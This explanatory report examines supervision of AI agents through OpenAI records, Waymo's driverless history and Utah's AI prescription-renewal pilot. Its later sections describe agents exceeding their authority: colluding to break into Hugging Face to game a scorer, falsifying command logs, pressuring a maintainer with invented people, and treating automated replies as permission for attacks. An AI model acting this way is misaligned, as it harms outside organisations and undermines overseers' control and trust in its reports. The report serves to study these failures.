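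The same researchers complained about "AI slop", low-quality output that needs close review before anyone builds on it. Such a review can find errors in mathematical work, for example. On 6 October, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions that a computer can check. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others.

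### How much supervision people keep

As people run more agents, they can no longer review everything the agents do. In October, OpenAI's agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day. A researcher who spent a full working day only reviewing would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. More than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, and over 10% had at least sixteen. Researchers in this position can check results and investigate problems, but they can't have read most of the actions before the agents took them.

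Outside OpenAI, the shift is smaller. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied people who use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Each week, more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once. The share of individual users who had submitted a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. The study was OpenAI's own, and two of the outside academics worked on it as paid contractors. Its figures show what people ask agents to do, but the agents may have failed many of the long tasks.

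People can delegate longer tasks to agents without giving up control. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #161 Part 1* that people who have used Claude for longer go back and forth with it more often and give it full autonomy less often, though the differences are small. This could be because experience teaches people where the agent goes wrong, or because cautious people are more likely to keep using it.

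Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, meaning that the model could do most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude produced some of the ratings behind this figure, so it was partly grading its own work. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously, according to Infobae. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to put the fix into use, which was the step that could do damage.

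### When a person finishes the job

Some companies have people take over tasks from an agent, and the user may not notice. Meta has been testing a phone feature for its personal agent, Muse, that calls American businesses to book appointments, check stock or get quotes. For half of its employees, Muse could pass a request to a trained human caller. *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* (Shivam) relays a Reuters report on Meta's internal posts about the test. The human callers succeeded 95% to 98% of the time, and the agent did worse when calling alone. The report does not give the agent's success rate, so the size of the gap is unknown.

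Some failures had little to do with the quality of the model. One employee reported that an insurance company kept hanging up once it recognized an AI caller. A more capable agent would still be cut off unless it could pass for a human, which would be worse in other ways. The clinic's agent would have the same problem with any pharmacy that refuses automated calls.

Human help also creates risks. Meta employees worried that sensitive details might reach call-center contractors, and one wrote that the company was "one bug away" from such a leak. Meta says feedback on the test was overwhelmingly positive and that it will release the feature only when it is ready and with proper disclosures.

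Google went through something similar with Duplex, an earlier system that phoned restaurants and other businesses. In 2019 the company disclosed that human callers started about a quarter of Duplex calls, and that people had to intervene in 15% of the calls the AI started. The AI handled about 64% of all calls on its own, even though Google had limited it to a few kinds of conversation. When Google introduced Duplex to a new kind of call, experienced operators supervised it live until it reached the required quality. A clinic could introduce its agent in the same way, one type of renewal at a time.

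Records of services like these can easily overstate what agents do alone. A company that counts booked tables can report a high success rate even if people made many of the calls. When Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a shopping agent in 2024, it said that people provided "occasional support" but did not disclose how often. Judging what an agent can do alone requires knowing the share of jobs it completed without human help, which few companies publish.

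### Two research papers that experts rejected

Independent researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving agents a real job and having experts judge the result. A team based at Princeton, including Stephan Rabanser of the reliability study, did this with what it calls shadow evaluations. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes the first two.

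The team found two groups of scientists with unpublished AI papers and asked them to write down their main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power to answer the questions and write their own papers. Because the scientists' papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. The scientists reviewed both of the agents' papers and clearly rejected them.

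The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them after quick trials on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent, though they could see their spending and the team had encouraged them to use the money.

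Two of the failures would be worrying even in much simpler work. The agents ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. And when the AI tools they used to review their drafts raised many of the problems that the scientists later found, the agents mostly added caveats instead of fixing them. An automatic check makes an agent safer only if the agent responds properly to a warning, or if the scaffold stops the agent until a person has dealt with it.

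Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have favored their own approach after months of work on the same questions. Open-ended research is also very different from routine office work. Still, the result fits OpenAI's records, in which agents do well at well-defined jobs and researchers complain about the agents' judgment.

### What companies allow

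Outside the AI laboratories, the main evidence on how much autonomy companies permit comes from surveys, which are weaker than records. VentureBeat surveys companies about agents that change production systems, the software that customers use. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August, 56% of respondents whose companies use autonomous agents said they allowed some changes without human review or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

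The drop may be partly due to differences in who answered. VentureBeat surveyed its own readers and panel members who chose to take part. August's 140 respondents were a different group from July's, with more people who make the final decision on buying AI. Plumb points out that the share also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. But the proportion of respondents using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. That many companies are unlikely to have adopted the tools in a few weeks, so the two groups probably differed in other ways too.

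In the same survey, 61% of respondents whose companies test AI systems before release had seen at least one system pass the tests and then fail in front of customers during the past year. The share of releases that failed could be much lower. If each release had a 1% chance of such a failure, a company that made 94 releases a year would have a 61% chance of at least one. Still, passing internal tests doesn't guarantee that a system will work for customers, which is a good reason for companies to keep a person in charge of the final decision.

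The August figures are more useful as a snapshot. Among companies using autonomous agents, 32% already let some changes go live without human review, and another 24% were working towards it. They allowed this only for specific low-risk agents or changes. An error in such software can be costly, but a company can often restore the previous version within minutes, and it usually doesn't need anyone's consent to take the risk.

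## Where machines already decide without supervision

Power companies and stockbrokers have let machines act alone for decades. When lightning hits a power line, a relay cuts the current in a fraction of a second, before an operator could read the alarm. Engineers trust the relay because it follows a short rule that they can test completely. Trading programs are more complicated, so brokers put hard limits on the orders these programs can send. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital, which lacked effective limits, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

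Driverless taxis are a better guide than relays to when people will trust a language-model agent, which doesn't follow a short rule as a relay does. Engineers train much of the taxis' software on examples instead of writing out every rule, a mistake can kill someone, and regulators can order the cars off the road.

### How Waymo removed the driver

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, gave impressive demonstrations long before it ran a large service. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an early Waymo car gave him a perfect drive around Palo Alto in about 2014. He thought then that the technology was very close to ready. Waymo's cars did not complete their first million miles without a driver until January 2023.

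| Period | Distance | Safety driver | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2016 | 2.1 million miles | Yes | 14 crashes |
| 2019 | 6.1 million miles | Yes | 47 contacts with other road users, including those in the next row |
| January 2019 to September 2020 | 65,000 miles | No | See above |
| Up to January 2023 | 1 million miles | No | 2 collisions serious enough to report to the police |
| Up to June 2026 | 271.3 million miles | No | 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers |

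The first row comes from *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis*, a study of their costs and health effects, and the next two come from *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users*. The last two come from Waymo (2023) and the safety page that Waymo keeps up to date.

In the early years, a person sat behind the wheel of Waymo's cars and could take over. Waymo simulated what would have happened if that person had not taken over, and predicted seven more crashes between 2010 and 2016, all caused by its own cars. This let the company estimate the danger of unsupervised driving without exposing anyone to it. While doctors still approve its agent's orders, a clinic could do the same by counting every renewal a doctor stops as one the patient would have received.

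Waymo then removed the driver gradually. Its first 65,000 driverless miles were about 1% of the miles it drove with safety drivers in 2019 alone. It also limited where the cars could go. It added one city at a time and did not offer freeway rides until 2025.

### How much safer the cars are

Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with that of people driving in the same cities. It calculates the human rate from police reports and adjusts it for the neighborhoods where its taxis drive most. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes involving a serious injury or a death over the 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had about three, including those that were someone else's fault.

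The 82% reduction in all injury crashes depends partly on an estimate that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to police. Waymo raises the human benchmark to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

Waymo has an interest in these results, but it takes its crash data from reports required by federal law, and outsiders can download the list of crashes. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that two independent analyses supported the company's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. Insurance claims provide another check because they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage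 claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population. The reductions were nearly as large when Waymo was compared with people driving the newest cars, with modern driver assistance.

Counting injury crashes also gave evidence sooner than counting deaths would have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million driverless miles, about a fortieth of the distance that RAND's calculation requires for deaths. A clinic could likewise learn from the errors a pharmacist catches, which are probably much more common than injuries, if those errors and injuries have the same causes.

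### Mistakes that cause no crash

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo taxis drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The taxis hit nothing and nobody was hurt, so neither incident adds to Waymo's crash figures. California's Department of Motor Vehicles still banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety.

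Waymo's long record could not show whether its cars were safer than human drivers on freeways, because the human benchmark excludes freeways. The company had tried to fix the problem before, pausing freeway rides after similar incidents in May and recalling nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. After the ban, Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips throughout the United States. On 19 November, it filed another recall over closed freeway lanes but was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

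Waymo's cars also passed stopped school buses in Austin 19 times, once just after a student had crossed in front of the car, and the company announced a software recall in December 2025. Federal regulators opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March.

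A fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still handle a few situations badly. The cars also share these weaknesses, as the three taxis in the construction zone did. A regulator might likewise stop a clinic's agent before anyone was hurt because of one weakness, even if its average record was excellent.

### Help from a distance

Driverless cars can still get help from people. Waymo reports that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The company says they advise the cars but don't control them. About half of the assistants are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

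Karpathy suspects that humans are more involved than passengers realize, and that companies have moved the driver out of sight without removing the job. But Waymo has too few assistants for people to be steering the cars for most of the journey. The fleet provides over 400,000 rides a week, so even if all 70 assistants worked without a pause, they would have less than two minutes for each ride. The average ride in 2025 lasted about 16 minutes, judging by the totals in Waymo (2025).

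In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman says that a car asking for assistance arguably drops for a few tens of seconds to Level 2 automation, which requires a person to supervise. On that view, the cars drive themselves most of the time and determine when a person supervises them.

That arrangement depends on a car detecting that it needs help. A car that doesn't detect a lane closure won't request help with it. Language-model agents are weak at this kind of detection. In the Princeton tests, GPT-5.2's stated confidence barely distinguished its successes from its failures. Remote help also depends on few cars needing it at once, which might not hold in an event like the San Francisco power outage, when robotaxis shut down.

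A clinic's agent can usually wait more safely than a driverless car can. A car that stops on a freeway creates a new danger, but a prescription renewal for a patient with two weeks of tablets left can wait until morning. Agents could therefore ask for help much more often than cars do, though this would reduce the savings that made them attractive.

### The march of nines

Karpathy draws a general lesson he calls the "march of nines" from his years at Tesla. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and like the Princeton researchers, he thinks each further nine takes as much work as the last. His team gained two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, an agent that started at 90% would take between five and seven and a half years to reach the clinic's standard of 99.99%.

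OpenAI's records suggest faster progress. If the odds of success kept growing as they did between March and October, its agents would gain a nine about every 15 months and make the same improvement in just under four years. Both calculations assume a steady pace, but Karpathy's claim is about how much work each nine takes, so a company that puts twice as many people and computers on the problem might finish one in half the time.

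Driving also shows how much reliability people expect in a dangerous job. Waymo's cars cover about ten miles for each ride, including the distance they drive empty, so roughly one ride in 150,000 involves a crash with an injury. At the human benchmark rate it would be one in 27,000, which still means that more than 99.99% of rides would have no such crash. These figures can't be compared directly with the failure rates of agents that fail a fifth or half of their tasks, because most failed office tasks injure nobody. The relevant figure for agents is their rate of dangerous errors, which success rates don't measure.

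Patel objected to using cars as a guide. He argued that much of the decade went into teaching cars to perceive the world and cope with unfamiliar scenes, and that language models already have much of that understanding. Putting an agent into a new profession might then be more like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy was not convinced, because the models are still fallible and have many gaps. He readily accepted another of Patel's objections, that companies can copy and change software far more easily than cars.

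Being able to copy an agent cheaply also makes testing faster. At four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet needs more than a year to drive 275 million miles, whereas a company could run an agent on 30,000 saved cases overnight. But the test requires somebody to know the right answer to each case. A car's sensors record a collision immediately, while a patient harmed by a bad prescription renewal may go to a hospital weeks later, and that hospital may never learn how the prescription was issued.

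The same speed multiplies the harm from rare errors. By Patel's figure, a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years. Even if a coding agent made only one mistake in seven years of office hours, a thousand copies would together average one in less than a day. Karpathy adds that a single software mistake could do almost unlimited damage, such as exposing the personal data of hundreds of millions of people.

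### Prescription renewals in Utah

The closest case to this report's clinic is a pilot that Utah launched in January 2026. An AI agent from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The agent checks the patient's identity and prescription history, asks clinical questions and looks for drug interactions and other warning signs. It then recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Patients pay $4 per renewal, Medical Economics (2026) reports.

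Utah restricts the agent much as Waymo restricted its cars. The agent may only renew a drug that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. State officials forbid it from handling controlled substances, changing a treatment or starting a new one, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and refer it to a Doctronic physician.

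Doctors were reviewing every order when the pilot began, although Fortune (2026) announced that an AI was prescribing medication with "no doctor required". They were still doing so in July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. Under the plan Healthesystems describes, doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. Medical Economics instead reports 250 decisions per drug class. In either version, the agent acts unsupervised once the advance review ends, even if a doctor later reads every decision.

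Doctronic's results for the first five months are encouraging but far from conclusive. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It escalated the other 28% of cases to a doctor. At those rates, the agent would recommend 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of them, which would go to the pharmacy if no one reviewed them first.

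Many of the 65 disagreements might be harmless. A doctor may want to see the patient first or prefer a shorter supply, and two doctors reading the same record would sometimes disagree too. Interpreting the 91% agreement rate properly requires knowing how often they would. Waymo had a human benchmark, but Utah's published figures don't include one. The rate can also overstate the agent's performance, because a doctor who sees its recommendation first may go along with it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but the state has begun an independent review.

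The sample is also too small to provide much information about rare dangers. If none of the 250 patients in the first stage experienced a dangerous error, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.2% on the error rate. If the same were true of all 1,250 patients in the first two stages, the upper bound would fall to 0.24%, or about one in 400, which is still 24 times the clinic's limit of one in 10,000. The first stage would also average little more than one patient for each of the 192 drugs. Having doctors review 250 decisions in each drug class would be much better, though the upper bound for each class would still be 1.2%.

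### Whether a renewal is routine

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news. In March, 11 of its members asked the state to halt it, citing the dangers of automatically renewing drugs with side effects or interactions. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the program's oversight board has five AI specialists and no doctors. State officials replied to the licensing board that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation.

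The American College of Physicians objects in principle to unsupervised prescription renewals. It argues that renewals are often more complex than they look, because a doctor may need to consider new symptoms, laboratory results and other illnesses. While handling a refill request, a doctor may discover that the patient is getting worse. An agent that asks the right questions might discover it too, but a patient seeking a quick $4 renewal may not mention breathlessness unless prompted.

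Supporters compare the agent with the care patients actually get. Some patients can't find or afford a doctor in time, and going a month without a blood-pressure drug is also dangerous. If the agent prevents many such gaps, it could improve patients' health overall even if it makes somewhat more errors than a careful doctor. The doctors' agreement rate doesn't measure this effect. Testing for it would mean following patients who use the agent and similar patients who don't, and counting hospital visits as well as wrong prescriptions.

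### What the law requires

Utah's agreement relaxes state rules for a limited time, but it can't override federal law. The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, which include some software. Congress exempted certain programs that advise clinicians, if the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. When a program acts without a clinician, no one is there to do that review, so removing the clinician can change a product's legal status even if the software stays the same.

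The FDA allows some programs to decide alone. In 2018 it authorized one that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and decides whether to refer the patient, without a specialist reading the image. The task is narrow, and a needless referral leads to little more than an extra appointment. A missed case is more serious, though regular screening offers another chance to find it.

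The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including many medical ones, so that people can oversee them effectively. Once that duty applies, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The Act doesn't generally require them to approve each action, except in remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A clinic with a stop button and trained staff might therefore comply even if its agent worked unsupervised in this report's sense.

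### Who pays for a mistake

Responsibility is easier to assign for a robotaxi than for a clinic's agent. Waymo develops the driving software, owns the cars and runs the service, so an injured person knows whom to pursue. Responsibility for a wrong prescription renewal could fall on the developer of the model, the company that built the scaffold, the clinic that chose the settings and the pharmacist who filled the order. As long as a doctor signs every renewal, that doctor carries much of the responsibility. Once doctors stop signing, the companies will have to divide it by contract, or a court will divide it.

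Insurers need claims data to price the risk, and Waymo has claims data from tens of millions of miles of driving. Waymo reports that it is working with the insurer Allianz Partners on insurance and claims before its planned launches in London and Munich. An agent that has just started renewing prescriptions has no such history, so an insurer may charge high premiums, cap the payout or refuse to cover decisions that no clinician reviewed.

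Shared flaws make agents harder to insure. Thousands of doctors rarely all face claims in the same month, but one bad update to a widely used agent could bring claims against every clinic that uses it at once. An insurer might accept the agent's average error rate and still refuse to cover so many of those clinics.

### How quickly permission could spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers who measured agents' reliability, expect such obstacles to keep adoption slow. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI's use in safety-critical work lags far behind its invention, largely because nobody can foresee every condition in which a complex system will operate. They see reliability as only one barrier between a capable model and its economic effects. Rabanser and colleagues explain that people and organizations still have to adapt after a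 dependable product exists. They recommend that companies set reliability thresholds for agents that work unattended, much as aviation requires certification before service.

Waymo's early history fits this view, since nine years passed between Karpathy's perfect ride and the millionth driverless mile. Its later growth fits less well. Between January 2023 and June 2026, the total driverless distance grew 271-fold, doubling about every five months on average, even though Waymo had to equip another car for each additional simultaneous ride. By contrast, a company could install an approved agent in every willing clinic within weeks.

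Utah also shows that institutions can move quickly. State officials licensed the pilot before there was much evidence, and continued it after members of the state's own medical licensing board asked them to halt it. Other governments may do the same where doctors are scarce. A serious injury in one of these early programs could delay approval elsewhere, even for better agents.

One approval probably speeds up the next more when the work is similar. Waymo admitted its first public riders in Houston and Dallas in February 2026 and opened to everyone there by August, but it has had to withdraw from freeways twice since 2025. A clinic that adopts an agent already proven elsewhere on the same drugs and similar patients is like Waymo entering a new city, while letting that agent change doses is more like Waymo starting to drive on freeways.

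## Agents that exceeded their authority

A language-model agent can do its assigned job well and still exceed its authority, whereas a Waymo taxi that enters a closed lane is doing its job badly. Suppose the clinic's agent lacks permission to open a patient's kidney tests, so it uses a password that a doctor left in an old message, then renews the right drug at the right dose. An audit of prescriptions would count that renewal as correct, even though the agent could use the same password to open every record in the clinic.

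An agent commits a scope violation when it does something that nobody authorized it to do, whether or not the task succeeds. Accuracy tests mostly miss these violations because they score only the result. A more capable agent makes fewer errors, but it can do more damage when it exceeds its authority. If a new model exceeds its authority half as often as the old one but does ten times the damage each time, the expected damage is five times as great.

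The damage that agents could do by exceeding their authority has grown quickly. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed (Engadget, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had told the models to attack the network, so they did not exceed their authority. It had also switched off their safeguards, left the network without human defenders and given the models a better starting position than it intended. Even so, an agent with these skills could probably get past some barriers that would have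 stopped its predecessor.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

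Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traces the attack to tests that OpenAI started on 8 July. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which had to exploit a specified software flaw and submit a hidden code as proof. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had received an impossible task by mistake. By 13 July the agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

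The agents seem to have been trying to get a passing score. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but they mistakenly assumed that the scoring program would reject a code obtained by the wrong method. They used exposed credentials and security flaws to get into Hugging Face and look for files that might reveal how the program worked.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognized that the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined because they expected it to help the group. Of 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was accelerating, over 90% quickly took part. This suggests a risk in having one copy of an agent check another. Besides sharing blind spots, copies that can communicate may cooperate to break the rules they are supposed to enforce.

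Some agents also learned to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, at least one recorded command differed from the one the agent had run. All the falsification they saw was small, and the reasoning they read was about fooling the scoring program, not people. But a clinic that reviews its agent's work at night depends on the same kind of record, so it should keep the log where the agent can't change it.

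OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In May, its agents had used an internal store of software packages to communicate, and in early July they compromised the store, causing an outage, according to OpenAI's August technical report. The outside investigators did not examine these earlier incidents or OpenAI's planned remedies. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important beyond the redactions marked in it.

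### Other cases in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was the largest of several incidents that became public between July and September. The Australian case and the first account of Anthropic's cases come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The UK case comes from AISI's *Incident Report*, and the last row comes from Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

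| Date | System | Setting | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Several OpenAI models, mainly an internal research model | Cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards | Break-in at Hugging Face and access to other companies' systems |
| Disclosed in July | Claude models | Cybersecurity tests connected to the internet by mistake | Unauthorized access to three organizations' systems |
| 25 to 28 July | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI cybersecurity test with internet access | Attempts to deceive real people and plant malicious code; AISI found no resulting harm |
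| Confirmed in September | An OpenAI agent | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Access to public and non-public files |
| September | An OpenAI research model | Training in an environment meant to have no internet | Contact with an outside chatbot |

Anthropic later counted four incidents of its own, all in tests built by the same outside partner. It searched for more by scanning its transcripts for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case of similar or worse severity. This suggests that serious incidents are rare, although one of the company's own models did the review.

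OpenAI's review has found more cases. By late October, the company had told over 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Some of this activity may have been trivial, such as a request to a website that an agent should not have contacted.

### How often it happened in AISI's tests

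The UK AISI's incident is especially useful because the institute published how many runs and violations there were. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

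The overall rate of 8% hides a large difference between models. The published counts imply these rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 21% is an unreliable estimate of the failure rate because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages that explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions resulted from one agent's sustained effort. If that agent had given up early, AISI might have recorded only a few violations.

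The case also shows that a stop button is only useful once someone detects a problem. AISI ended every run within an hour of the first alert, but the violations had begun up to three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up a monitor to watch the agents as they worked.

AISI also tested OpenAI's models in a simulation, where they could not harm anyone, and published the results in September. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorized supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. If AISI ran each model equally often, the smallest number of runs per model that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. Even with that few runs, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

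Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgment, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking first makes an agent safer only if it has to wait for a person to answer, so a clinic could lose this protection by letting its scaffold answer the agent's questions automatically overnight.

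AISI then rewrote the instructions to specify that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated target outside that scope. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. It could have been more reckless because it expected no real victims, or more careful because it expected to be watched.

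### What switched-off safeguards mean for ordinary use

In both sets of AISI tests, the models ran without their cyber classifiers, the filters developers use to block hacking. Evaluators switch these off to find out the most a model can do. The released models come with the filters on, and AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The test results therefore don't justify expecting a fifth of a clinic's Mythos agents to deceive strangers.

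But these filters would give a clinic only partial protection, because they are designed to detect cyberattacks. An agent that opens the wrong patient's record, or changes a dose when it is only authorized to renew prescriptions, uses the same commands as it does in legitimate work. The clinic would need its own limits on which records and tools the agent can access.

The best evidence on office work comes from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, was significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorized transactions, lose data or get around controls in realistic workplace settings. In another OpenAI test, Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. But Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's simulation.

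Both results can be correct. Developers can train a model to avoid violations they have already seen, and it may then behave well in tests that resemble those cases but badly in a new situation. AISI notes that a full assessment requires finding failures that have not occurred in earlier models, and calls this an open problem. A clinic faces a milder form of the problem, because its supplier can show that an agent no longer commits last year's violations but can't show that there are no others still to be discovered.

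### Faulty tests or a growing tendency

Some evidence suggests that these were testing faults that better preparation can correct. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks. Anthropic's tests had internet access by mistake, and Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. AISI gave agents internet access on purpose but, as OpenAI notes, did not tell them which uses were allowed. In some AISI runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going out of scope. Testers can fix all of these faults with solvable tasks, closed networks and clear rules.

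Agents also get impossible requests in ordinary work, though. OpenAI's researchers sometimes make them, and a clinic's agent would get one whenever a patient asked for a prescription renewal that required a missing test result. The agent should stop and tell someone, but one that has learned in training to get a passing score by any available means may look for a way around the missing result instead.

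Other evidence suggests that agents tend to exceed their authority, and that this becomes more dangerous as they become more capable. Mythos 5 went out of scope in some runs even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. In AISI's simulation, the rate of completed attacks rose with each newer OpenAI model. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and possibly the last.

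However, the simulation does not isolate a model's tendency to attack, because completing an attack also takes skill. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 40% of runs. If one succeeds in three-quarters of its attempts and the other in a sixth, they will complete attacks in 30% and about 7% of runs, close to the figures for Astra and Sol. AISI did find that Astra carried out various kinds of unauthorized attack activity more often than the older models, so skill may not explain the whole rise. But three models from one company are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI's workplace tests suggest that training can reduce some violations as capability grows.

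The testing faults gave the agents an opportunity to do harm, but they do not explain why hundreds of agents took it after recognizing that the attack was out of scope. High-stakes work therefore needs a scaffold that makes forbidden actions impossible, because a written instruction to stay within bounds is not enough.

Making it impossible for an agent to exceed its authority is harder with the most capable models. When OpenAI set agents to search its own training environments for weaknesses, the agents found ways to get limited internet access through almost every service that still had an outside connection. A clinic has far fewer security engineers than OpenAI, so it might do better with a weaker model that handles prescription renewals equally well. Renewing a blood-pressure drug doesn't require the ability to find unknown software flaws.

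### Pauses and a shelved model

The incidents have already slowed companies' development of new models. In August, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. In September, after the research model reached the outside chatbot, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, although an 11-day pause ending on 1 October would have started on about 20 September.

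OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access and intends to continue until it considers its safeguards adequate. It says its red-team agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. But METR and Redwood announced in October that they had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Training offline might slow the development of agents for work on the live web, although developers can use saved or simulated websites for some of that training.

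OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

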